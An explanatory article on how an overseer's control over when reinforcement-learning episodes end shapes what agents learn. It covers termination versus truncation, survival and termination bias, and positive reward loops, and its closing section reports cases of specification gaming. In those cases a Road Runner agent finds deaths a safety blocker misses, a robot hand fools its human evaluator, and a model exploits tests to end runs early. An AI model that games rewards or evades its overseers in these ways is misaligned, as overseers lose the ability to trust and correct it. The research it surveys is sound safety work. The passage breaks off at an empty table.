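# How an Overseer's Control over When an Episode Ends Shapes What AI Agents Learn

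## What does it mean for an overseer to decide when an episode ends?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts, receives numbers that rate the results, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that earns higher totals. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A game of chess ends by its own rules, but in many of the tasks AI agents do, such as driving a car or answering a customer, a person or another model watches the agent and can end the episode. That watcher is called the overseer, and the act of ending the episode is called the stop.

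An overseer's power to stop an episode matters for training because the agent's behaviour can affect when the overseer stops it. A nervous passenger stays in the car longer if the driver is smooth, and more users probably leave a chatbot if its answers sound final. If ending earlier or later changes the total reward, training can push the agent to hasten or delay the stop, even if nobody intended it.

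Suppose a charity uses a language model as a drafting assistant to write funding applications. In each round the assistant produces a draft, and a reviewer at the charity either sends comments or closes the session. Each session is one episode, and the reviewer is the overseer. Real systems come fairly close to this. *CollabLLM* (2025) presents an assistant trained with simulated users on tasks that included document writing. In a study with 201 paid online workers, those who wrote with its help were 17.6% more satisfied than those who had conventionally trained models, and they saved 10.4% of their time on average, so a session can be both shorter and better.

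### Rewards, returns and estimates

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do: for every situation, it gives a probability for each possible action. Learning consists of changing the policy. Reward is a single number that arrives after each step, and the return is the total of those numbers over the episode, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The second reward counts γ times its face value, the third γ² times, and so on:

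return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose a drafting session runs for five rounds and earns rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with γ at 0.5. (The numbers come from an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook.) The return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2.

Practitioners mostly use a gentler discount than that. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. So discounting alone gives an agent a mild reason to reach a reward sooner. Murphy also interprets discounting by γ as assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step. That chance stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas an overseer's stop probability, the chance that the overseer ends the episode at a given step, can rise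 or fall with the agent's behaviour.

The remaining rewards are unknown partway through an episode, so many learning algorithms keep a value estimate, a running guess at the return the agent can expect from its present situation if it sticks to its policy. The continuation value is the return the agent can still expect if the episode goes on. After round three of the session above, the rewards still to come are 3 and 2, so the continuation value is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. A learner can calculate this value by waiting for the session to finish and adding up the discounted rewards. Or it can bootstrap, which means using its own estimate of the continuation value in place of rewards it has not yet seen. Bootstrapping allows learning before an episode is over, but it also requires a decision at the end of every episode about whether there is any continuation value left to estimate.

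### Termination and truncation

If the reviewer closes the session after round three, the rewards so far are −1, 2 and 6, and their discounted sum is 1.5. The session's total value still depends on a convention.

A termination is an ending that the learning algorithm treats as final, with no reward possible afterwards, so the continuation value is zero and the return stays at 1.5. A truncation is an ending that the algorithm treats as an interruption, so the continuation value still counts. If the learner estimates that value at 4, discounting over three steps reduces it to 0.5, and the return becomes 2. The algorithm therefore learns from a different return in each case, even though the drafts, the reviewer and the scores are the same.

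The rule that nothing can follow a termination is a bookkeeping convention. In Sutton and Barto's formulation, an episode ends by entering a special state that leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward, and the value of that state is zero by definition. After the episode ends, the charity may still submit the application the next morning and win the grant, but that result won't affect what the agent learns unless someone feeds it back as reward.

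Whether the end of an episode is treated as a termination or a truncation affects how the agent behaves. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a racing agent that must complete a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, it does not matter that the car is about to crash just past the finish line, because the episode ends before the crash can happen. If the end is a truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, going somewhat slower to avoid the crash.

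Programmers have often failed to distinguish the two kinds of ending. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the interface's predecessor marked every ending with a single signal, "done", and that most users treated all endings alike. In July 2022, the Foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly. The interface now reports the two kinds of ending separately.

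The definitions do not settle whether an overseer's stop is a termination or a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts as truncation any ending caused by a condition outside the task's own definition, which would seem to include a reviewer closing a window. But *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022), which studies episodes ended by an outside observer, treats the stop as a termination by sending the agent to a state that gives no reward from then on. Someone has to choose how to treat the stop, and that choice becomes part of what the agent learns from.

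### Why an overseer stops

The most familiar reason to end an episode is danger. A driving instructor hits the second brake pedal when the pupil drifts toward a cyclist. Tennenholtz and colleagues mention the similar cases of passengers in self-driving cars and operators who watch over factories or the cooling of data centres.

An overseer may also end an episode because it judges the work complete. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains language models to play the human side of a conversation, treats people leaving as a sign that they have the information they came for or have completed their task. Such models are called user simulators, and they can often end the conversation. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a simulator from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, under which it must send a stop message and nothing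 else once its goal is satisfied. An overseer's judgment that the work is complete may be wrong, because it may not see all of the work clearly.

Then there is patience, or budget. A caller hangs up after the third transfer to the wrong department; a client tells the lawyer to stop because the money has run out. Patience tends to wear down by degrees, and Tennenholtz and colleagues have a formula for that. Each of the agent's actions adds some hidden cost to a running total C, and at each step the overseer stops the episode with probability

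1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b is a constant that stands for the overseer's initial tolerance. With b at 4, an overseer with no complaints stops at any given step with a chance of about 2%. When the total reaches 4 the chance is 50%, and at 6 it is 88%. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour may make up for earlier mistakes. The agent never sees the costs, only whether the episode went on.

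Finally, an overseer may end an episode because they are ready to give a verdict. For example, an examiner might end an oral exam after ten minutes because she has settled on the grade, even if the candidate hasn't finished anything. The grade may be a fail. Ending the exam shows that she is confident in the grade, but she may still be wrong.

The charity's reviewer might close a session because the draft quotes a donor's medical records, because it seems ready to send, because her workday is over, or because she has seen enough to decide that the charity should not apply at all. Unless someone records the reason, the learner gets the same event in all four cases.

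In simpler tasks, the ending always means the same thing, so it reveals a lot about the reward. The documentation for imitation, a software library for agents that learn from human examples and preferences, warns about this. One standard exercise ends in success, when a car reaches a hilltop, and another ends in failure, when a pole falls over. In either one, a method that is supposed to work out the whole reward from human behaviour can get by if it learns only whether reward is positive or negative, because the sign is enough to make the agent hurry to the end or stay away from it. The sign would not be enough with a reviewer who sometimes stops because the draft is excellent and sometimes because it is hopeless.

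### Stopping, scoring and telling the learner

Who may end an episode, who scores it, and what the engineers tell the learning algorithm about the ending are three separate questions, though people often confuse them when they talk about an agent being "stopped." The charity's reviewer might both end and score an episode, for instance if her clicking "approve" closes the session and awards the reward. Or the charity could let her close sessions but have the final drafts scored a week later by a panel that doesn't know how long each session took. In both arrangements, the engineers still have to label the ending a termination or a truncation, or hide it from the algorithm.

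An overseer can end an episode without telling the agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes agents that learned Atari games from feedback on short clips of play. The researchers noticed that endings leak information about the task even when the agent cannot see the score. They still reset the games but didn't signal to the agent that a life or a game was over, so it experienced one continuous episode. When the feedback came from a program instead of a person, they replaced the ending with a penalty in every game but Pong, and the agent had to learn that penalty from the feedback, like everything else.

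In the opposite arrangement, the learner hears of the ending but nobody scores it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested a case of this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, using a simulated lunar lander and an overseer that could trigger an emergency stop. They started with a policy that already had some skill and set up the training to keep the agent close to it. In one run they fixed the reward for being stopped at zero, so the reward itself gave the agent no reason to change its policy, but they labelled each stop a termination. The agent learned to avoid stops and drifted away from the old policy, and its success rate collapsed. Their explanation is that a stopped agent can no longer collect whatever else its objective offers, so the ending works as a penalty even though nobody assigned one. This is one simulated task, and the size of the effect may differ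 on others. The same mechanism operates in the drafting example, where the termination label alone lowered the return by half a point.

### Endings that are not an overseer's stop

A fixed time limit ends the episode at a set step, whatever the agent does. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish limits that are part of the task, as in a timed match, from those that engineers impose during training only to give the agent more varied experience. In a timed match, the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. Many systems combine a limit with an overseer. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a conversation ends when the simulated user produces an end marker or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. The agent can influence when the user produces the marker, but not the maximum.

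The agent's own decision to finish is different again, because it may not end the episode. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools over several requests, the agent calls a "finish" function when it considers a request dealt with, and the simulated user then replies with a follow-up. Similarly, the drafting assistant may announce that the application is ready, but only the reviewer can close the session. An agent that can't end the episode itself can do so only by influencing the judgement of whoever can. If that overseer is a model, its habits may stay the same long enough for the agent to learn them. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains agents on whole conversations with a simulated user that stays frozen throughout.

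A stop ends only the current episode and does not shut the agent down permanently. In the standard formulation, the next episode starts independently of how the last one ended, and the drafting assistant will have another session tomorrow. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider an even milder form, in which a person halts the agent, which carries a penalty, and takes over for a set number of steps. Whether an agent might come to seek or resist being switched off for good is a separate question.

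The drafting assistant cannot end a session, but its drafts affect how soon the reviewer does. It might learn to write a good application in two rounds instead of five, which is what the charity wants. It might learn to make a thin application look finished and so cause early closure, where an episode ends before the work is done or the evidence has been gathered. It might also learn to hold back an easy improvement so that it can earn reward for it in the next round.

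## When does an agent gain from an earlier ending, and when from a later one?

Suppose the drafting assistant can choose between two drafts, one of which makes the reviewer more likely to close the session. Whether training pushes the assistant toward that draft depends on whether the reward it receives if the reviewer stops now is larger than the reward it can still expect if she continues.

### The value of an action when someone may stop the episode

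The comparison needs five quantities:

- r is the reward for the current step.
- h is the stop probability.
- G is the payoff at the stop, meaning any reward that comes with the stop itself. It could be a bonus for approval, a penalty for an emergency halt, or nothing.
- V is the continuation value from the next step onward.
- γ is the discount factor.

With probability h the overseer stops the episode and the agent collects G. With probability 1 − h the episode goes on, and the agent can expect V, discounted by one step. So the value of an action is

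r + hG + (1 − h)γV,

which is the same as r + γV + h(G − γV). If an action raises h by some amount and changes nothing else, its value changes by that amount times (G − γV). The agent therefore gains from a higher stop probability exactly when G is greater than γV.

In the five-round session from the previous section, the continuation value after round three was 4 and γ was 0.5, so γV is 2. If closing the session earns no reward, a draft that raises the chance of closing by ten percentage points lowers the assistant's expected return by 0.2. If the charity gives a reward of 5 for an approval that closes the session, the same draft raises the expected return by 0.3. The assistant would then gain by submitting a draft that scores less than 0.3 points worse, as long as the reviewer is ten percentage points more likely to close the session on it. Early closure can arise this way even if there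 is no flaw in how the charity scores the drafts themselves.

The formula also explains why the lunar lander that Pronovost and colleagues trained learned to avoid stops that gave zero reward, because γV was greater than G. If the engineers had labelled each stop a truncation, the learner would have counted γV whether or not the overseer stepped in, and only a reward or penalty attached to the stop itself could have made stopping better or worse than continuing.

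### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose an agent is ten steps away from finishing a task. Each step gives a reward of −1, finishing adds 5, and γ is 1. If the agent goes on to finish, it gets −10 + 5 = −5. If the overseer ends the episode now, it gets 0, so the agent does better with the earlier ending.

Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises it from −1 to 1. Going on is then worth 10 + 5 = 15, and the agent does better if nobody stops it. The task and the differences between good and bad steps are unchanged, but the agent now gains from a later ending instead of an earlier one. Any shift larger than 0.5 would have this effect, since the two options are worth the same when the reward per step is −0.5.

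The number of steps left also matters. With the original numbers, continuing is worth 5 minus the number of steps left, so the agent gains from a stop when more than five steps remain and loses from one when fewer remain. An agent trained on a single reward function can therefore learn to hasten the stop early in an episode and delay it later.

Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behavior is best if all episodes have the same length. Suppose an agent that gives up must stay for the remaining ten steps and receive the usual −1 for each. Giving up then returns −10 and finishing returns −5. After adding 2 to every step, giving up returns 10 and finishing returns 15. Finishing still returns 5 more, because the shift adds 20 to each. The same holds with discounting, because adding a constant c to each of T steps raises the return by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which the agent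 can affect only by changing the episode's length.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general rule that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if, from every situation, all the ways the episode could continue have the same length. If the lengths can differ, the constant may change which policies are best. For example, in a task where each step toward a goal has a negative reward, adding a constant that makes the step reward even slightly positive causes every optimal policy to avoid the goal.

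Engineers who train simulated robots have long used the constant on purpose. They often end an episode as soon as the robot falls, which speeds up training, but if the reward consists only of costs, falling stops those costs from accumulating. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a pendulum that the controller must balance. With costs and early termination combined, the optimizer could get stuck on a solution that drove the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further cost. The paper describes two remedies, a penalty on the final step and an "alive bonus" on all the others. In the formula, the penalty lowers G and the bonus raises V. The researchers also thought that earlier papers had not emphasized the danger enough.

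*HuMBLE* (2026), a system for robot locomotion, still uses the bonus, giving a constant positive reward at each step to discourage premature termination and keep the total reward above zero. Chatbot designers sometimes do the opposite and give the agent a constant negative reward for every turn.

### Agents that imitate an expert

A designer chooses the alive bonus. In imitation learning, training produces the reward instead, and for some years researchers built a similar constant into it, sometimes unintentionally.

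In adversarial imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing the task and train a network, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. For each action, the discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to choose actions that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's. Researchers have mostly computed this reward with one of two formulas, −log(1 − D) or log D.

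The rewards −log(1 − D) and log D rank any two actions in the same order, but the first is never negative and the second is never positive. When D is 0.5, for instance, they are 0.69 and −0.69. The usual software gives no reward after an episode ends, so G is zero. An agent trained with −log(1 − D) can then only lose from an ending, while one trained with log D can only gain. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the resulting tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

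*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how survival bias can make imitation fail in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1 once before continuing to the goal. The expert never steps back, so the agent gets almost no reward for that step, but it collects the reward for going from 1 to 2 twice. With an ideal discriminator and γ at 0.99, the agent gets a higher return from the detour (1.06) than from the expert's route (0.77), using base-10 logarithms.

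Jena and colleagues work out when such loops earn more reward than finishing. They consider a discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert action and zero for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn R, or it can step off the expert's route and back on again forever. Looping earns R every second step, which is worth γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is at least as good as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or higher. At 0.99, a typical setting, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

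The bias is strong enough to teach some tasks without any expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent learned nothing about the demonstrations. It received the same positive reward at each step and could earn more only by making the episode last longer. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

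The same formula, −log(1 − D), did badly on tasks where the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach one of three blocks, or push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. When the agent was trained with this formula and got no reward after the episode ended, it completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

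### Giving the ending a learned value

Discriminator-Actor-Critic repairs this by letting reward continue after the episode ends. The agent enters the special end state of Sutton and Barto's formulation, known as an absorbing state, but the reward there, r_a, is no longer fixed at zero. The discriminator scores it like any other. The payoff at the stop becomes

G = γr_a + γ²r_a + γ³r_a + … = γr_a/(1 − γ).

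With γ at 0.99, an r_a of 0.1 gives a G of 9.9. To implement the absorbing state, Kostrikov and colleagues added one number to each observation. Once the episode was over, they set that number to 1 and everything else to 0. They had the learner build up the value step by step, because plugging the formula for G directly into training was much less stable. If the expert usually finishes and the agent doesn't, the absorbing state looks typical of the expert, so its reward is high and the agent gains from ending. If the agent falls over and the expert never does, the absorbing state looks typical of the agent, and ending earns little reward. With this fix, the robot arm learned quickly from the human demonstrations.

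The repair in effect makes all episodes equally long, because each one continues forever, even after the agent has finished. A constant added to every reward, including those after the agent has finished, therefore favours neither staying nor leaving.

The repair has a weakness when an episode can end in more than one way. Everything in the absorbing state's observation except the marker is 0, so the discriminator receives the same input whether the agent reached the goal or died on the way, and the same learned G applies to all endings. If much of the expected reward comes from having finished, a wrong ending can give the agent almost as much reward as the right one.

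Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. Apart from the time limit, both end only on success. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens, regardless of the red. In DistShift both the goal and the lava along the walls end the episode. The researchers trained each method three times, with 1,000 expert demonstrations, and recorded 20 attempts per run. The success rates were:

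| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing-state repair | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Survival bias was nearly total among agents with the never-negative reward, which ran until the time limit in every world. Termination bias shows most clearly where the researchers fixed D at 0.5, so that the agent received the same penalty at each step and no information about the expert. That agent solved Empty perfectly, but in GoToDoor it learned to end the episode at the nearest door, which was only sometimes the red one. The absorbing-state repair did about as badly there, with 26%.

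Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the last row, log D − log(1 − D). They call it neutral because it is positive when the discriminator rates a step as more likely the expert's than the agent's, and negative otherwise. An agent that steps off the expert's route now loses R and gains only γR by stepping back on, so looping lowers its total reward. The formula did best in all three worlds with failure endings. However, each figure in the table comes from only three training runs, so one bad run could change it a lot. The researchers also used their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a different learning algorithm. Kostrikov and colleagues had noted that early in training, the discriminator can easily tell a beginner from an expert, so this formula gives mostly negative rewards and agents often learn to end the episode before they learn anything else.

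An overseer's stop is likely to be this mixed kind of ending, as the charity reviewer's is. A learner that observes only "closed" has to give good and bad endings the same value, unless the reward just before the stop differs between them.

Wang and Li (2021) found what looks like the reverse in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*. They tried eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The never-negative formula, −log(1 − D), did well on all six, scoring between 0.91 and 1.10 on a normalized scale. The never-positive formula, log D, did well on two and scored about zero on the other four. The neutral formula scored about zero on three. Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than previously thought, and that the bias toward quitting is much more common.

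The choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. The four tasks where log D failed involve walking or hopping, and the episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent that avoids every ending already does much of what its designers wanted. The two where log D succeeded, a running cheetah and a reaching arm, last a fixed number of steps whatever the robot does. All eight formulas did about equally well there, as the equal-length rule predicts. Agents trained with another formula, which gave a reward of at least 1 for every step however unlike the expert's behavior, learned nothing useful on one task and did poorly on three others, all of which can end early. Wang and Li suspect that this guaranteed reward harms learning at the start of training.

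*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for imitation methods, includes a pair designed to catch this kind of confusion. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method with a built-in preference for staying or leaving will do well on one version and fail the other. A benchmark made up mostly of tasks in which a robot must not fall resembles only the +1 version.

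### When people give the reward

Several years before the work on imitation, Knox and Stone (2012) found the same problem in rewards that people gave by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they reexamined data from 46 people who had taught agents either to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more reward than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

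A trainer who is generous in this way is likely to leave at least one loop in the task where the rewards for each lap add up to more than zero. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. If γ is 1, the agent can circle forever for an unlimited return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can match. If γ is 0.99 and the loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, the return from circling is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may still be more than the agent would get for reaching the goal.

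To test this, Knox and Stone took models of the rewards that 19 people had given in mountain car and had an agent learn from each model for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps each. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the hilltop in time. At 0.99, 18 of them did. The researchers watched five of the agents trained with γ at 1, and all five were going in circles. The agents had generally performed well at first and then got worse as training went on. For all 19 models, the agent collected more reward per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0, so the learning algorithm was working.

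These trainers had taught an agent that cared only about immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a more farsighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live to cross a grid of 30 cells. Each agent had one of five values of γ. Success again fell as γ rose. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards contained at least one positive circuit. Some trainers did adapt. One, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, said of the two keys that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

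A simple fix is to set γ to 0, which makes γV zero, so the agent loses nothing when the episode ends. Knox and Stone found that every earlier project on learning from human reward had discounted more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, though nobody had pointed out the pattern. With γ at 0, however, the agent ignores later rewards and can't learn what the goal is, so the trainer has to guide it step by step.

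*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) tried removing the ending instead. An agent that reached the goal was returned to the start, with no signal that an episode had ended. In the formula, the payoff for reaching the goal became γ times the value of the starting position, so a trainer who gave a lot of positive reward raised the value of finishing along with everything else. Of the 107 trainers, those whose agents had a γ of 0.99 succeeded most often, although the differences among values of γ below 1 were not statistically significant. In the version with endings, high values of γ had done clearly worse.

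The farsighted agents also seemed to learn more about the task. Knox and Stone started each of the 19 agents that people had trained successfully at a discount factor of 0.99 from ten different cells off the best route. Eighteen reached the goal from all ten. When they blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one agent at 0.9, one at 1 and none below 0.9.

They then added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In the original task, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because reaching the goal was the only way to make the punishment stop. When the pit also ends the episode, constant punishment teaches the agent to head for the pit instead. This is another case of termination bias, here caused by a human trainer's feedback. Agents again did better when neither the pit nor the goal ended the episode. The advantage was clear for an algorithm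 that kept its estimates for the whole grid up to date, but not for one that mostly updated nearby cells.

That second kind of algorithm is closer to what large tasks require, and it struggled even in the grid without the pit. With endings removed, its agents took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the more thorough algorithm. Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward makes familiar places look better than unexplored ones, whose estimates are still zero, so the agent stays where it has already been. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a similar limit in mountain car. At γ = 0.99, removing the ending saved an average of 153 steps per episode, but the agents still did much worse than at lower values of γ. They advised using low values of γ for practical applications at the time and leaving tasks that combine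 high γ with no endings to research.

### What an ending reveals about the task

So far the ending has mattered because of the reward it brings or cuts off. It can also reveal the task, as in the earlier hilltop exercise. Similarly, if a maze episode ends early only at the exit, an agent penalized for each step will find the exit without anyone describing it.

Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, tested how much an agent could learn this way. Dsouza took an imitation method that works from images and removed the part of the training that used the expert's demonstrations, leaving a discriminator that gave a negative reward for every input. Agents trained on this signal quickly learned several mazes, including one that takes an expert about 60 steps, while the full method failed. The maze results show that an agent can pass an imitation test without imitating the expert.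 In a grid with lava, where dying also ends the episode, the agent without demonstrations learned nothing. Rewards fixed at a constant did not work either, although the arithmetic suggests they should, possibly because of the difficulty of learning from images or the choice of γ.

Christiano and colleagues hid the endings of Atari games from their agents to prevent leaks of this kind. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* was meant to show that agents could learn from human judgements alone, so the researchers removed all variable-length episodes. These included episodes in simulated robotics tasks, which normally end when a robot falls over or otherwise leaves a permitted range. The researchers let these episodes continue and replaced the ending with a penalty for being out of range, which the agent had to learn from feedback.

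Fixed lengths also helped with a problem in the mathematics of preferences. The people in the experiment compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. If S₁ and S₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

If both clips have k steps, adding a constant c to the reward for every step multiplies every term in the fraction by e^(kc), and the factor cancels. The comparisons therefore contain no information about c, even though c determined whether the agent in the ten-step example was better off going on or stopping. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards so that they averaged zero. That choice is harmless when episodes have equal length, but when episodes can end early, it might determine whether the agent seeks the ending or avoids it.

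*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests that this may be part of why researchers who learn rewards from preferences so often force their tasks to a fixed length. It describes an alternative in which each ending is followed by an unlimited series of zero-reward steps, and such steps are included in the learner's data. This fixes the zero point of the reward scale, so c is no longer arbitrary.

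Running every episode to a fixed length is easy in a game or simulator, although Dsouza points out that it is then unclear what an agent should do with the steps left after it reaches the goal. Fixed lengths are harder to maintain with a real overseer. A driving instructor who brakes for a cyclist can't let the episode continue to see what the pupil would have done, so episode lengths will vary, and the value the learner assigns to being stopped will affect what it learns.

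## Which cases of agents exploiting the end of an episode are documented?

Researchers have documented many agents that gained by ending an episode or by keeping one going, but few of these cases involve an overseer. A case shows that an overseer's control shaped what an agent learned only if the overseer could choose to end the episode, the agent's behaviour affected that choice, and training rewarded the agent for affecting it. Most documented cases don't meet all three conditions. Usually the scoring was faulty, or the agent tended to stop early and nobody has traced this to its training.

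### Dying for points in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. Agents trained on the game's score have learned to get the bird killed at the right moment, which sends it back to repeat part of the first level. The agent earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

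In Road Runner, the reward was the score, and the game gave the agent another run through the easy first level when it died. Training taught the agent to die because, in terms of the stop-probability formula, the payoff from repeating that level was larger than the continuation value of moving on. This works only if the learner counts points scored after the death. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied the exploit in *Trial without Error*. For another game, Space Invaders, they trained an agent with a setting that treated each lost life as the end of an episode. Under that setting, a second run through Road Runner's first level would have been worth nothing to the learner.

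Saunders and colleagues wanted to train an agent that never died on the first level. For four and a half hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down version of the game. Whenever the agent was about to do something fatal, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to copy these decisions and take over from the researcher with the game at full speed. The researcher and the blocker could prevent an ending that the agent had reason to seek, but they did not end episodes themselves.

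The blocker prevented deaths that resembled those in its training data. An early version kept the death rate low for 16 million frames, until the agent found a way to die that looked different. The bird ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker did not intervene, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the blocker. After that, the agent died about once in 10,000 frames, one-fiftieth as often as without oversight. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognize, the blocker prevented all of them.

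So the overseer explains part of this case. The scoring made dying worthwhile even without an overseer, but the agent died in that particular corner because the blocker failed to recognize the danger there. The agent didn't need to know that a blocker existed, because random exploration eventually led to a death that the blocker didn't prevent, and the points that followed reinforced the behavior.

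An agent may also keep reaching a bad ending without gaining from it. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the catastrophes never stopped entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting what it had learned about the mistake and having to make it again. A high rate of a particular ending is therefore weak evidence that the agent has an incentive to reach it.

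### Other games and simulations

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report collecting around 60 examples of agents that satisfy the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designers wanted. In one example, which they credit to Dario Amodei and Jack Clark (2016), an agent avoids reaching the end of a boat race in the game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to finish as quickly as possible and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, but it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

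The boat learned to circle during training, and crossing the finish line would have ended the race under the game's rules. This is the positive circuits problem that Knox and Stone found in rewards from human trainers. In this case, though, a designer had written the reward in advance, and no overseer was deciding when to end the episode.

In another case, a model did influence when the episode ended. Researchers trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a shooting game, where the agent had to survive by dodging fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that, in some attempts, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the agent could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a certain way. It postponed the ending by finding inputs for which the network predicted no danger. But the network was only predicting how the game would continue.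 It wasn't evaluating the agent or assigned to stop a bad run.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled its human evaluator. However, the evaluator only supplied feedback for the reward, and a favourable judgement did not end the episode. If it had, the hand would have learned to end the episode early.

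### Language-model agents that finish too soon

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in training at OpenAI that used an exploit to end test runs early. The exploit spread to nearly every environment in which the model was being trained.

Most other evidence on language models comes from running already trained models on a set of tasks and counting how the runs ended. In these tests the agent usually ends its own episode, by calling a function such as "finish" or handing in a report. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the task is fully completed. It calls the opposite failure, carrying on after the task is done, "termination miss."

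Other researchers use similar terms differently. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, define premature termination more narrowly, as giving up at the first sign of trouble in carrying out the work. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) records an "early stop" when an agent runs out of steps (the default limit is 30) without producing an answer.

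Four sets of results give some idea of the rates. Fei and colleagues tested eight agents, each a model combined with the software that runs it, on 100 research tasks, most of them based on recent papers. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. *DevicesWorld* (2026) covers tasks that span several devices, and *FDE-Bench* (2026) covers setting up the environment in which software will run.

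| Source | What the researchers counted | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
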